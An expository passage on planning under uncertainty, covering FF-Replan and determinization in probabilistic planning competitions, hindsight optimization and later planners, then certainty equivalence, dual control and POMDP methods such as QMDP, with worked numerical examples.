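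*Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) limits how deeply a knowledge base may nest general statements such as "for every house, there is a region", so its method needs only a few invented names to stand for all unmentioned objects. For example, if a knowledge base names three houses and nests its statements two deep, the method adds two names, and a rule about pairs of houses has 25 cases to check instead of nine. Running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but the method gives provable bounds on a probability, not always an exact value. A planner using these bounds might face the same choice as an agent that knows only that a bridge's risk is between 0.5% and 5%.

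## FF-Replan: a deterministic planner in probabilistic competitions

The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, in 2004, gave every planner the same problems in PPDDL, so the entrants had the exact probabilities that Pollock's rover lacks. Yet the winner, FF-Replan, relied on a planner built for problems without uncertainty, and used the probabilities only to decide which outcomes to ignore. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) gave the first technical description of the planner and admitted that it had obvious shortcomings.

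For each problem, a server sent the planner a starting state and a goal. The planner replied with one action, and the server drew an outcome at random and sent back the new state. They repeated this exchange until the planner reached the goal or ran out of time. Each planner had 15 minutes for 30 attempts at a problem. The organisers counted the successful attempts and the number of actions in each.

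### How FF-Replan works

FF, short for Fast-Forward, is a planner that Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001. It searches forward from the current state and estimates how far each state is from the goal by solving an easier problem in which actions never undo anything. FF-Replan uses it as follows:

1. Before acting, it determinizes the problem, replacing each uncertain action with one or more actions that have a certain outcome.
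2. It runs FF on the result to get a plan from the current state to the goal.
3. It stores each state the plan should pass through, together with the action to take there, and carries out the first action.
4. If the new state is in the store, it takes the stored action. Otherwise, it runs FF again from the new state.

Suppose a robot trying to pick up a block succeeds 75% of the time and drops the block on the table the other 25%. *Single-outcome determinization* keeps one outcome per action. The version that won in 2004 kept the most likely one, so FF planned as if the robot never dropped anything. *All-outcomes determinization*, which Yoon and colleagues adopted later, turns the attempt into two separate actions, "pick up and hold" and "pick up and drop", and FF can use whichever helps reach the goal. To carry out either action, the robot makes the same attempt and replans if it gets the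 other outcome.

With all outcomes available, FF-Replan takes an action only if it could begin a sequence that reaches the goal. But FF treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a near-certain one, because it receives no probabilities.

### The scores

Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the 2004 problems after the competition. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal. A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal.

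| 2004 domain | Dead ends | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (9 problems) | No | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Boxworld (5 problems) | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filing | No | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Air travel | No | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tyres, with a breakdown service | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tyres, without one | Yes | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 10% | 17% | 0% |
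| Tower of Hanoi | Yes | 0% | 37% | 57% |

In Blocksworld and Boxworld, the planner that matched FF-Replan used human advice about the domain. Most of the other planners solved few or none of these problems. Their methods calculate the best action for each state in a large part of the state space, which grows quickly. Ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements of towers and fifteen about 66 trillion, while a plan to build one tower passes through a few dozen. A planner that considers every outcome but finds no plan in 15 minutes scores worse than one that ignores most outcomes and keeps trying.

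The two tyre domains come close to a controlled experiment because they differ in whether the driver can recover from a flat tyre. In both, driving sometimes causes a flat, and only one of two routes has spare tyres along it. In one domain, the driver can also call a breakdown service, which incurs a penalty. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded every time with the service and in only 7 of 30 attempts without it, where another planner succeeded in all 30.

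Single-outcome determinization failed every time in the air travel domain, where each journey needs a final action that has a very small chance of working, and the planner must repeat it until it does. The most likely outcome of that action is that nothing happens, so the single-outcome version had no way to reach the goal. The all-outcomes version assumed the action would work and repeated it whenever it didn't.

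FF-Replan was not entered in the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues tested both versions on its problems, with 15 problems in each domain.

| 2006 domain | Dead ends | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | No | 77% | 86% | 100% |
| Elevators | No | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Random | No | 73% | 100% | 65% |
| Zeno (air travel) | No | 7% | 100% | 27% |
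| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52% | 52% | 43% |
| Drive | Yes | 0% | 71% | 56% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 0% | 54% | 23% |
| Schedule | Yes | 0% | 51% | 54% |
| Tyres | Yes | 82% for all-outcomes, 69% for single | 82% | 91% |

The all-outcomes version, which used no probabilities, reached the goal in an average of 77% of attempts across the nine domains, against 54% for FPG, the official winner. The single-outcome version, which had won in 2004 and used the probabilities to pick the most likely outcome, averaged only 41%.

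The all-outcomes version was sometimes inefficient even when it succeeded, which the success rates don't show. In Blocksworld, its successful runs averaged 73 actions, while a planner that solved every problem averaged 37. In Pitchcatch, it averaged 588 actions and FPG averaged 20, but the all-outcomes version succeeded more than twice as often, so the two averages cover different attempts.

### A short plan and a safe one

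Suppose an agent can reach its goal by either of two routes. Route A is a single action that works with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end. Route B has three steps, each of which works with probability 0.5 and can be repeated until it does. Once the agent has completed a step of route B, it cannot switch to A.

Route B always succeeds eventually, and its three steps take an average of two attempts each, or six actions in total. But both versions of FF-Replan choose route A, because their plan for it has one action and a plan for route B needs at least three. Single-outcome determinization allows the one-action plan because the goal is route A's most likely outcome, and all-outcomes determinization allows it because it includes every outcome. The agent therefore fails 40% of the time, and replanning cannot help because no plan leads out of the dead end.

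Route A is sometimes the right choice. If each action has a cost of 1 and the dead end has a cost of *D*, the expected cost is 1 + 0.4*D* for A and 6 for B, so A is better if *D* is below 12.5. If a failure on route A only sent the agent back to the start, A would take about 1.7 actions on average (1/0.6), and FF-Replan would be right to choose it. As at the bridge, the agent needs the probability and the cost of failure to choose correctly, but FF-Replan takes A regardless of both.

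All-outcomes determinization can also lead FF to produce plans that depend on an accident. In *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014), a simulated robot cleared a desktop using rules it had learned from experience. One rule was for putting a ball on a cube, which usually worked, but sometimes the ball fell onto the table. If the goal was to get the ball onto the table, FF-Replan could plan to put it on the cube and have it fall off. Yoon and colleagues suspected that a similar shortcut had made FF faster in Blocksworld, where dropping a block puts it on the table in one action instead of two. If the block didn't drop, recovering took only a few extra actions.

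Keeping only the most likely outcome did not solve the robot's problem, partly because the learned rules sometimes split one intended result into several. Suppose a cube lands in the right place upright with probability 0.3, in the right place on its side with probability 0.3, and on the floor with probability 0.4. The most likely outcome is that it lands on the floor, although the robot succeeds 60% of the time. If the ontology didn't distinguish upright cubes from cubes on their sides, the most likely outcome would be success. The plan can therefore depend on a distinction that is irrelevant to the goal.

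### Probabilistically interesting problems

FF-Replan's victory led some researchers to suggest that replanning might be all that probabilistic planning needed. Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, answered by defining the problems on which a planner that determinizes loses something important. They called these *probabilistically interesting*. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) explains their conditions informally:

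- *Several paths lead to the goal.* If there is only one, every planner that finds it does equally well.
- *The agent can influence which path it follows.* At some state, two actions must give different chances of ending up on a particular path. If luck alone decides, better planning cannot help.
- *There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially.* Two actions must carry different risks of reaching it, and the goal must still be possible after either. If an action could lead only to a dead end, even FF would leave it out of a plan.

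The choice between routes A and B meets all three conditions. Ordinary Blocksworld doesn't, because the worst that can happen is a dropped block.

Little and Thiébaux give the example of a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it carries a 40% risk of a fatal fall. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder put back, but this plan takes two actions because the person must still climb down. Both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb down without the ladder.

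A planner can avoid this mistake by giving each outcome a weight of −log *p*, where *p* is its probability, and choosing the plan with the smallest total weight. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the planner chooses the sequence of outcomes most likely to occur exactly as planned. Calling for help succeeds with probability 1 and climbing alone with probability 0.6, so the planner calls for help. But it still chooses route A over B, because the probability that all three steps of B work at the first attempt is 0.5³ = 0.125, which is less than A's 0.6, and the method doesn't account for being able to try again.

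| Determinization | On the roof | Choice of route |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome only | Climbs alone (60% success) | A (60%) |
| All outcomes, fewest actions | Climbs alone (60%) | A (60%) |
| All outcomes, cost of −log *p* | Calls for help (100%) | A (60%) |

Whether a problem counts as probabilistically interesting depends only on the chance of reaching the goal. Suppose one action reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, while another route reaches it in three certain steps. The problem has no dead end, so it is not probabilistically interesting. Yet all-outcomes FF-Replan keeps trying the single action, which takes ten attempts on average instead of three steps.

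Most of the 2004 competition's problems did not meet the conditions, since only three of the 20 had dead ends. Yoon and colleagues agreed that FF-Replan did well because most competition problems did not bring out the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They suggested that future organisers run a replanner on their problems to make sure it did badly.

The 2006 results are harder to dismiss this way. Five of the nine domains had dead ends, and the all-outcomes version came first in three of them and second in the other two. Yoon and colleagues attributed its lead mainly to speed. They also found that considering the explosions in the exploding blocks domain mattered much less than it had in 2004. In the tyre domain, many problems needed no careful choice of route, and in others FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky. So a problem can meet the three conditions and still put a replanner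 at little disadvantage, because the conditions don't specify how large the avoidable risk must be. For example, a dead end with a probability of one in a million makes a problem interesting by this definition, but a fast planner that ignores it will usually beat a slow one that accounts for it.

### Planning over sampled futures

Yoon and colleagues proposed two ways to take probabilities into account while still using FF. In *policy rollout*, the planner simulates each available action many times, lets FF-Replan choose every action after that, and picks the first action with the best average result. Simulations that start with route A succeed 60% of the time. The first step of route B works half the time, and the agent then reaches the goal. When the step fails, the agent is still at the start, and the simulated FF-Replan takes A. The success rate for starting with B is therefore 0.5 ×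 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, so the planner chooses B, and chooses it again if the step fails. A prototype improved significantly on FF-Replan in the 2006 exploding blocks domain.

The other proposal was *hindsight optimization*, which Givan had earlier helped apply to congestion in computer networks. The planner draws many possible futures at random, each fixing in advance how every action would turn out at each time, and FF solves the problem for each future. FF cannot choose the convenient outcome, as it can in all-outcomes determinization, so an event with probability 0.1 helps in only about a tenth of the futures.

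In their 2007 sketch, Yoon and colleagues combined these solutions by having the planner choose the action that most often came first in FF's plans. This would still fail on the two routes. Route A works in 60% of futures and is the shortest plan in those, so the planner would choose it. In 2008, Yoon, Fern, Givan and Subbarao Kambhampati published a version that scores each possible first action by its average result over the sampled futures. Route A then scores 60%. With a limit of 20 steps, route B reaches the goal in more than 99.9% of futures, so the planner chooses route B.

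Hindsight optimization can also fail, because FF plans each future as if the agent knew what was coming. Suppose the agent can take a ferry that reaches the goal 60% of the time, or enter a hall with two doors. Each door independently leads to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. Each sampled future fixes which doors work before FF plans, so FF finds a route through the hall whenever at least one door works, which happens in 75% of futures. The planner therefore prefers the hall to the ferry, but once inside, the agent has to guess and succeeds only 50% of the time. With ten doors, the hall's score rises to 99.9%, but the true chance of success is still 50%. For the same reason, the method assigns no value to finding out which door works before choosing.

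Very unlikely successes cause the opposite problem. Suppose an air travel problem needs three final actions to work, each with a 1% chance per attempt. Within 20 attempts, only about 0.1% of futures contain three successes. If the planner samples a few dozen futures, it will probably find that every action leads to failure in all of them, so it will have no basis for choosing. All-outcomes FF-Replan keeps trying, as it did successfully in 2004. Allowing more attempts or sampling more futures would help, but FF has to solve a problem for each sampled future, so the planner would lose much of the speed that made FF attractive.

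### RFF and learned determinizations

Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter developed RFF (Robust FF), which won the 2008 competition. RFF starts with an ordinary FF plan and simulates it with the true probabilities to estimate how often the agent would reach a state for which it has no action. It runs FF from such states, adds the new plans to the old one, and repeats the process until the estimated chance of having to replan falls below a set limit. If a plan has ten actions and each has a 10% chance of an unexpected outcome, the agent has about a 65% chance of needing to replan. RFF can reduce this chance considerably by planning for the most likely unexpected outcomes before the agent starts acting.

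The limit resembles the ε in Goldman and Boddy's planners, but it applies to the chance of replanning, which may be anything from a nuisance to impossible. Recovery plans also don't help an agent that has already chosen route A, because it can't recover from that route's dead end. A planner has to revise the first choice, and to do that it must compare the risks of the two routes.

Other researchers have written programs that learn which outcomes to keep. Such a program tries different determinizations on small problems, checks how well the resulting plans work under the true probabilities, and uses the best determinization on larger problems. For the tyre problem without a breakdown service, a good choice is to assume that every drive causes a flat tyre. FF then has to take the route with spares. Similarly, if the program keeps only the dead-end outcome for route A, FF finds only route B.

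This keeps the planner fast because the program handles the probabilities in advance. But like a built-in threshold, the chosen outcome can become wrong when the costs change. If the dead end on route A cost only 5, the planner would still take B, at an expected cost of 6 instead of 3.

*Replanning with Guarantees for Planning under Uncertainty* (Schmalz, 2021) presents CoGNeRe, an algorithm that uses deterministic planning and still finds the best policy. It represents a policy as a combination of deterministic plans and loops. A linear program accounts for the probabilities and finds the best combination under a set of linear constraints. The algorithm then searches for another plan that would improve the combination, and if it finds one, it adds the plan and solves the linear program again. When no such plan exists, the current policy is optimal. Schmalz proves that the algorithm reaches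 this point in finite time.

CoGNeRe handles dead ends by letting the agent give up in any state for a fixed penalty. On the two routes, this penalty serves as *D*, so the algorithm would prefer A when the penalty is below 12.5 and B when it is above. CoGNeRe shows that a deterministic method can be part of correct planning under uncertainty. But Schmalz had to build the linear program around the deterministic search so that the probabilities determine which plan the search looks for next. Adding probabilities to the search's answer afterward would not have the same effect.

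### Later competitions and current research

From 2011, the competition used a different language, RDDL, in which many things can change at random during one step. All-outcomes determinization works badly on such problems. If 20 computers in a network can each fail independently, a single action has more than a million possible outcomes, and FF would need a separate action for each. The organisers also began to score planners by the reward they collected over a fixed number of steps, so reaching a goal eventually was no longer enough.

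Thomas Keller and Patrick Eyerich's planner PROST won in 2011 and 2014. It samples possible outcomes according to their probabilities and gradually concentrates on the actions that have done best. It gets its first estimates by solving a determinized version of the problem. A poor determinization can slow PROST down, but further sampling can correct those estimates, whereas FF-Replan had to act on the results of its determinization.

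A planner based on PROST won again in 2018. Geißer, Speck and Keller's *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (2019) examines each of that competition's eight domains and identifies flaws in the scoring formula. As in 2006, a planner's rank depended partly on how the organisers set up the test.

Researchers still use FF-Replan both as a baseline and as a component. *POrTAL* (Conway, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has to bring a cup to an office kitchen. The cup has an 80% chance of being on a desk and a 20% chance of already being near the kitchen. FF-Replan assumes that it is on the desk and sends the robot there first, even if the robot will pass the kitchen on the way. Suppose the kitchen is three steps away and the desk is five steps beyond it. Going to the desk and then back to the kitchen takes 13 steps wherever the cup is. If the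 robot checks the kitchen as it passes, it needs only three steps when the cup is there, which lowers the average to 11.

Their planner, POrTAL, picks a possible location for the cup at random, according to the probabilities, has a classical planner make a complete plan for it, and adds that plan to a tree of possible futures. It then concentrates on planning from the points where an observation could show that the cup is not there. In Conway and colleagues' tests, POrTAL generally produced shorter routes to the goal than FF-Replan. It also found good plans faster than POMCP, a random-sampling method that is certain to find the best policy only if it has enough time. The advantage was clearest when uncertainty was moderate, such as when the robot had a map but did not know where an object was. Each action in these tests had only one possible outcome, so the results do not show how POrTAL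 would deal with a gamble like route A.

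## Feedback control and hidden states: when a best estimate is enough

FF-Replan did well on many problems while ignoring probabilities, but only experiments showed which ones. Control engineers have identified a class of problems in which acting on a single best estimate, known as *certainty equivalence*, is provably optimal, however uncertain the estimate is. This approach can fail when an agent's actions change how uncertain the outcome is or how much the agent will learn.

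### Why the variance can drop out

Suppose a boat is *x* metres to one side of its course, and a steering correction *u* moves it to *x* + *u*. The cost is the square of the remaining distance, (*x* + *u*)². The pilot doesn't know *x* exactly, but her beliefs about it have a mean of *m* and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of *v*. The expected cost is

E[(*x* + *u*)²] = (*m* + *u*)² + *v*.

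No correction changes the variance *v*, so the best one is *u* = −*m*, which cancels the mean. If the mean is 3 metres, she should steer back by 3 metres whether the variance is 1 or 100. A larger variance only raises her expected cost. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) proves that the variance doesn't affect the best correction in one-step problems of this type in general, where the true expected cost and the cost calculated from the best estimate differ only by a constant.

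The best estimate here has to be the mean. If the pilot is 60% sure that the boat is on course and 40% sure that it is 10 metres off, the most likely distance is 0 metres and the mean is 4 metres. Acting on the most likely distance gives an expected squared error of 0.4 × 100 = 40, while steering back by 4 metres gives 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 36 = 24. She needs the probabilities to calculate the mean, but can forget them afterwards.

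The cost also has to be quadratic. Suppose there are rocks just beyond the course, so that each metre short of it costs 1 and each metre past it costs 9. If her error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, she should aim 1.28 metres short, which leaves a 10% chance of ending up past the course. The average cost is then about 1.8, against 4.0 if she aims at the course itself. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, she should aim 2.56 metres short, so the right correction depends on how uncertain she is, as the right choice at the bridge did.

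### The separation principle

Most controllers act many times and observe the system only through noisy sensors. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) sets out the standard problem:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A* *x*ₜ + *B* *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *v*ₜ.

The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as a boat's position and speed, *u* is the control, and *y* is what the sensors report. *A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how the control changes it, and *C* what the sensors measure. The disturbance *w* and the sensor error *v* are random. The controller must minimise the average of a quadratic cost, which penalises both the outputs *y* and large controls. The best control is

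*u*ₜ = *K* *x̂*ₜ,

where *x̂*ₜ is the mean of the state given everything the controller has done and observed. The matrix *K* is the one that would be best if the controller could see the state exactly. An engineer can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, a result known as the *separation principle*. Apart from some technical requirements, it holds under these conditions:

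- The next state and the sensor readings depend linearly on the current state, and the next state depends linearly on the control.
- The cost is quadratic.
- The disturbances and sensor errors follow bell curves (they are *Gaussian*) and are independent over time.
- The engineer knows *A*, *B*, *C* and the typical size of the noise.
- Nothing limits the control, such as a rudder that can turn only so far.

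Under these conditions, the control moves the mean by a known amount but does not change the uncertainty around it. At each step, this uncertainty adds a cost that the controller cannot change.

If the control has limits, *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* extends its result beyond one step only for part of the state space. For example, a boat that might later need more rudder than it has may do better to turn early. The condition that noise is Gaussian is easier to relax. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) proves a version for a much wider class of noise, using the true conditional mean instead of the simple estimate that Gaussian noise allows. It also points out that early researchers often took shortcuts in their proofs because they overlooked that a nonlinear controller can make the system's behaviour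 non-Gaussian even if the noise is Gaussian.

Certainty equivalence removes probability from the choice of control but not from the estimate, which engineers usually calculate with a *Kalman filter*. The filter tracks a mean and a variance. Suppose it predicts that the boat is at 10 metres, with a variance of 4, and a sensor with a variance of 1 reads 12 metres. The filter gives the reading a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6 metres and the new variance is 0.8. If the prediction's variance had been 1, the weight would have been 0.5 and the estimate 11 metres. A designer who chose the wrong variances would make the controller act on the wrong estimate.

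These variances do not depend on the readings, so an engineer can calculate all the weights in advance. In a system that runs for a long time, the weights usually settle to fixed values. The controller can then store just its current estimate and a few constants, with no explicit probabilities. Like the office robot with a stored table, it acts optimally because somebody used probabilities to design it.

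### When the strength of the control is uncertain

Now suppose the pilot knows *x* but not how well the rudder works. A correction *u* moves the boat by *bu*, where *b* has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected cost is

E[(*x* + *bu*)²] = (*x* + *u*)² + *u*².

If she treats the best estimate of *b* as certain, she chooses *u* = −*x*. The first term is then 0 but the second is *x*², so on average she does no better than if she hadn't steered. The best correction is *u* = −*x*/2, which gives *x*²/4 + *x*²/4 = *x*²/2, half as much. The variance matters now because *u* multiplies it, so a larger correction makes the result more uncertain.

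If the variance of *b* is *s* and its mean is still 1, the best correction is −*x*/(1 + *s*).

| Variance of *b* | Expected cost of *u* = −*x* | Best correction | Expected cost of the best correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01*x*² | −0.99*x* | 0.0099*x*² |
| 1 | *x*² | −0.5*x* | 0.5*x*² |
| 3 | 3*x*² | −0.25*x* | 0.75*x*² |

Certainty equivalence is close enough to optimal that an engineer could reasonably use it when the variance is 0.01, but when the variance is 3, its loss is three times that of leaving the boat alone.

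### Acting in order to learn

The halved correction is best if the pilot steers only once. If she steers repeatedly, she can also learn about the rudder from how the boat responds. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this *dual control* in 1960. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* (2023) describes the dual effect as the interplay between how a control changes the state and how it changes what the controller can estimate. Earlier adaptive controllers learned from past observations, but as *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, a dual controller also accounts for future ones.

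For example, suppose the rudder may have been connected backwards, so *b* is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The boat is 10 metres off course and will stay there unless the pilot steers. The mean of *b* is 0, so a controller that acts on this estimate expects steering to have no effect and has no reason to steer. A controller that also accounts for the variance won't steer either, because the expected squared distance off course after one correction is 100 + *u*², which is lowest at *u* = 0. Either controller would leave the boat where it is, and over ten steps the squared distances would add up to 10 × 100 = 1,000.

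A dual controller would start with a small correction. If *u* is 1, the boat ends up 11 or 9 metres off course, at an average cost of (121 + 81)/2 = 101. The result shows which way the rudder works, so the controller can then return the boat to its course, and the cost of the remaining nine steps is zero. If waves also moved the boat at random, a correction of 1 metre might be too small to show which way the rudder works. A correction of 5 metres would be more informative, but the average cost for that step would be 125.

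Rudders are a good case for this because, as Rantzer (2026) points out in *Minimax optimal dual control*, a controller can learn how a system behaves without control by watching it, but must use its controls to learn what they do. Rantzer finds an exact solution for systems with a single control. The solution is *minimax*, meaning that it protects against an imagined opponent who chooses the disturbances and the unknown parameters. The controller adds a random component to its control to learn more until it has enough data, then becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalence controller. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) gives a similar solution for a problem that includes the backwards rudder, where the sign of the control's effect is unknown. These controllers explore without a prior probability for *b*, so exploration doesn't by itself require a belief state.

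Exact solutions like these are rare, because the controller has to plan for everything it might learn. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) reports that the optimal dual controller has been called "impossible" to calculate for real processes. Most practical methods approximate it.

Separation can also fail when every parameter is known. In an example from *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026), one control carries a penalty and doesn't affect the state, but it changes what the sensors can observe, like switching on a lamp. A controller designed by the separation principle never uses this control because it doesn't help to move the state. The sensors therefore provide nothing useful, and the controller in effect follows a fixed sequence of actions. Other controllers achieve a lower total penalty by using this control to keep the state observable.

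### Hidden states and the tiger

A mean and a variance can be a poor summary of a belief. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the two are equally likely, the mean is halfway between the fifth and sixth floors, where the robot can't be. The most likely floor isn't enough either, because a lost robot may need to read a sign before doing anything else.

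They model such problems as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. A POMDP specifies the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent never sees the state directly, so its policy assigns an action to each belief state.

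In their best-known example, an agent stands in front of two doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward is behind the other, with equal probability. Opening the safe door scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

Opening a door at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. After one report, the better door is safe with probability 0.85, but opening it is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the probability rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%, and opening the door is worth about 6.7 before subtracting the penalty for listening. Opposite reports cancel out, so the agent's belief depends only on how many more reports it has heard for one side than for the other. The table shows the results when the agent waits for a given lead before opening a door, which ends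 the game.

| Lead required | Probability that the door is safe | Value of opening it | Average number of reports needed | Value after listening costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

A lead of three is best here. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the game restarts with a new tiger after the agent opens a door, and their best policy requires a lead of only two, because time spent listening delays the next reward. If opening a door takes one step, a lead of two earns about 1.08 per step and a lead of three about 0.98. The agent's beliefs are the same in both versions, but how sure it should be before acting depends on what else it could do with its time.

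The agent can follow this policy without storing probabilities. It only has to count, from −2 to 2, how far one side is ahead of the other. Kaelbling and colleagues' method can derive such a counter automatically from a solution over belief states. But if the reports are 65% accurate instead of 85%, the agent needs a lead of five, and a designer has to solve the problem again to find that number.

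### What an observation is worth

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves that, before subtracting any penalty for making it, the expected value of an observation is never negative for an agent that maximises expected utility. This is because the agent could always ignore the observation and do what it would have done without it. An observation has positive value only if some result would change what the agent does.

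The tiger problem shows why it can be a mistake to value observations one at a time. Suppose the agent can also walk away for a payoff of 0. One report has no value, because opening the better door would still have an expected payoff of −6.5, so the agent would walk away whatever it heard. Two reports agree 74.5% of the time, and opening the door they favor then has an expected payoff of 6.7. Together the reports are therefore worth about 5, more than the 2 deducted for listening twice. An agent that considered only the next report would never start listening. Pathfinder had the same limitation when it recommended one feature at a time.

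The value of an observation also depends on the rest of the plan. *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes a robot that must paint a part, then ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed. The part has a 30% chance of being flawed, and a flawed part starts out with a visible blemish. An inspection detects the blemish 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Ignoring the small chance that the painting fails, a robot that ships every part is right 70% of the time. If it inspects the part first, it makes a mistake only when a flawed part passes inspection, which happens 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time, so it is right 97% of the time.

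Paint covers the blemish but doesn't repair the flaw. If the robot successfully paints the part before inspecting it, the inspection reveals nothing about the flaw, and the success rate falls back to 70%. A designer therefore can't assign a fixed value to "inspect" and add it to an ordinary planner. The planner has to model how each earlier action changes what the inspection will reveal.

### QMDP and the detour

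A POMDP would be much easier to solve if the agent were about to find out the state. *QMDP*, a method that researchers credit to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, makes this assumption. For each possible state *s*, it calculates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of taking action *a* and then acting optimally with full knowledge of the state. It then averages these values over the agent's belief state *b*:

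*Q*(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) × *Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over the states *s*.

QMDP therefore accounts for the agent's current uncertainty but not for the uncertainty it will have after its next action. Arora and colleagues claim that QMDP never listens in the tiger problem. In their version, listening is perfectly accurate, the safe door is worth 100 and the tiger's door 0. But by their formula, listening scores −1 + 100 = 99 and opening a door scores 50, so QMDP listens. In the single game with the original payoffs, listening scores −1 + 10 = 9, so QMDP opens a door only after hearing the tiger three more times behind one door than behind the other, which is the optimal policy.

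QMDP gets this right by accident, because it assumes the agent will learn the tiger's position whatever it does. If the agent could also wait at no cost, waiting would score 10 and listening only 9, so an agent using QMDP would wait forever and learn nothing. Arora and colleagues are therefore right to warn more broadly that QMDP gives an action no extra value for revealing more than another.

This is a serious problem when an agent has to make a detour to learn where it is. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, test planners on a problem called Light Dark. The agent is somewhere on a line and can move 1 or 10 places in either direction, losing 1 point per move. It gains 100 points if it stops at position 0 and loses 100 if it stops anywhere else. Its position sensor is exact at position 10, where there is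 light, but has a typical error of 10 places at position 0.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. Stopping immediately is worth 0 on average. If it jumps 10 places towards the light, the sensor will show whether it is at 10 or 11. It can then go back and stop at 0 for a total of 98 or 97, an average of 97.5. QMDP gives this plan the correct value. But it gives moving one place to the left a value of 98.5, because it assumes that the agent will then know its position. The agent will actually be at −1 or 0 and still have almost no idea which. So QMDP chooses the small step over the detour, and the same assumption favours another small step afterwards.

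Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared QMDP with three planners that simulate possible futures. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 simulations, and its last column shows whether observing carries an extra penalty.

| Problem | QMDP | POMCP-DPW | POMCPOW | PFT-DPW | Extra cost of observing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag (a pursuit) | −10.5 | −10.6 | −10.3 | −11.1 | Little |
| Light Dark | −6.4 | −7.3 | 56.1 | 57.2 | A detour |
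| Submarine hunt | 28.0 | 28.3 | 69.2 | 77.4 | Sonar alerts the target |

POMCP-DPW was designed for POMDPs, yet it did no better than QMDP. It simulates sensor readings to predict what the agent might believe later. When readings can be any real number, no two simulated readings are the same, so each one is linked to only one simulated state. The planner treats the reading as if it revealed the state exactly, so it can lose the uncertainty while planning even if it starts from a correct belief state. POMCPOW and PFT-DPW avoid this by keeping several possible states for each reading and weighting each state by how likely it is to produce that reading.

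QMDP is good enough if the agent can get useful information without taking extra actions. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's driving problem, a car has to change lanes without knowing how aggressive the other drivers are. It can learn this just by watching them as it drives. A planner that had failed on Light Dark did best on this problem, because searching further ahead mattered more than representing beliefs accurately.

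### Planning over beliefs

Exact planning is usually impossible for large POMDPs. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but unlimited time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that, for agents that act indefinitely, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value.

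In the tiger problem, a four-step plan has to specify one of three actions now and after each possible sequence of reports. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. For five steps, there are about 600 trillion. Kaelbling and colleagues' exact algorithm discards most plans without examining them, but it became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, note that the best policy may be infinitely large. They search only for policies with a fixed amount of memory, like the tiger counter. This search is still intractable in general, but much easier for some restricted problems.

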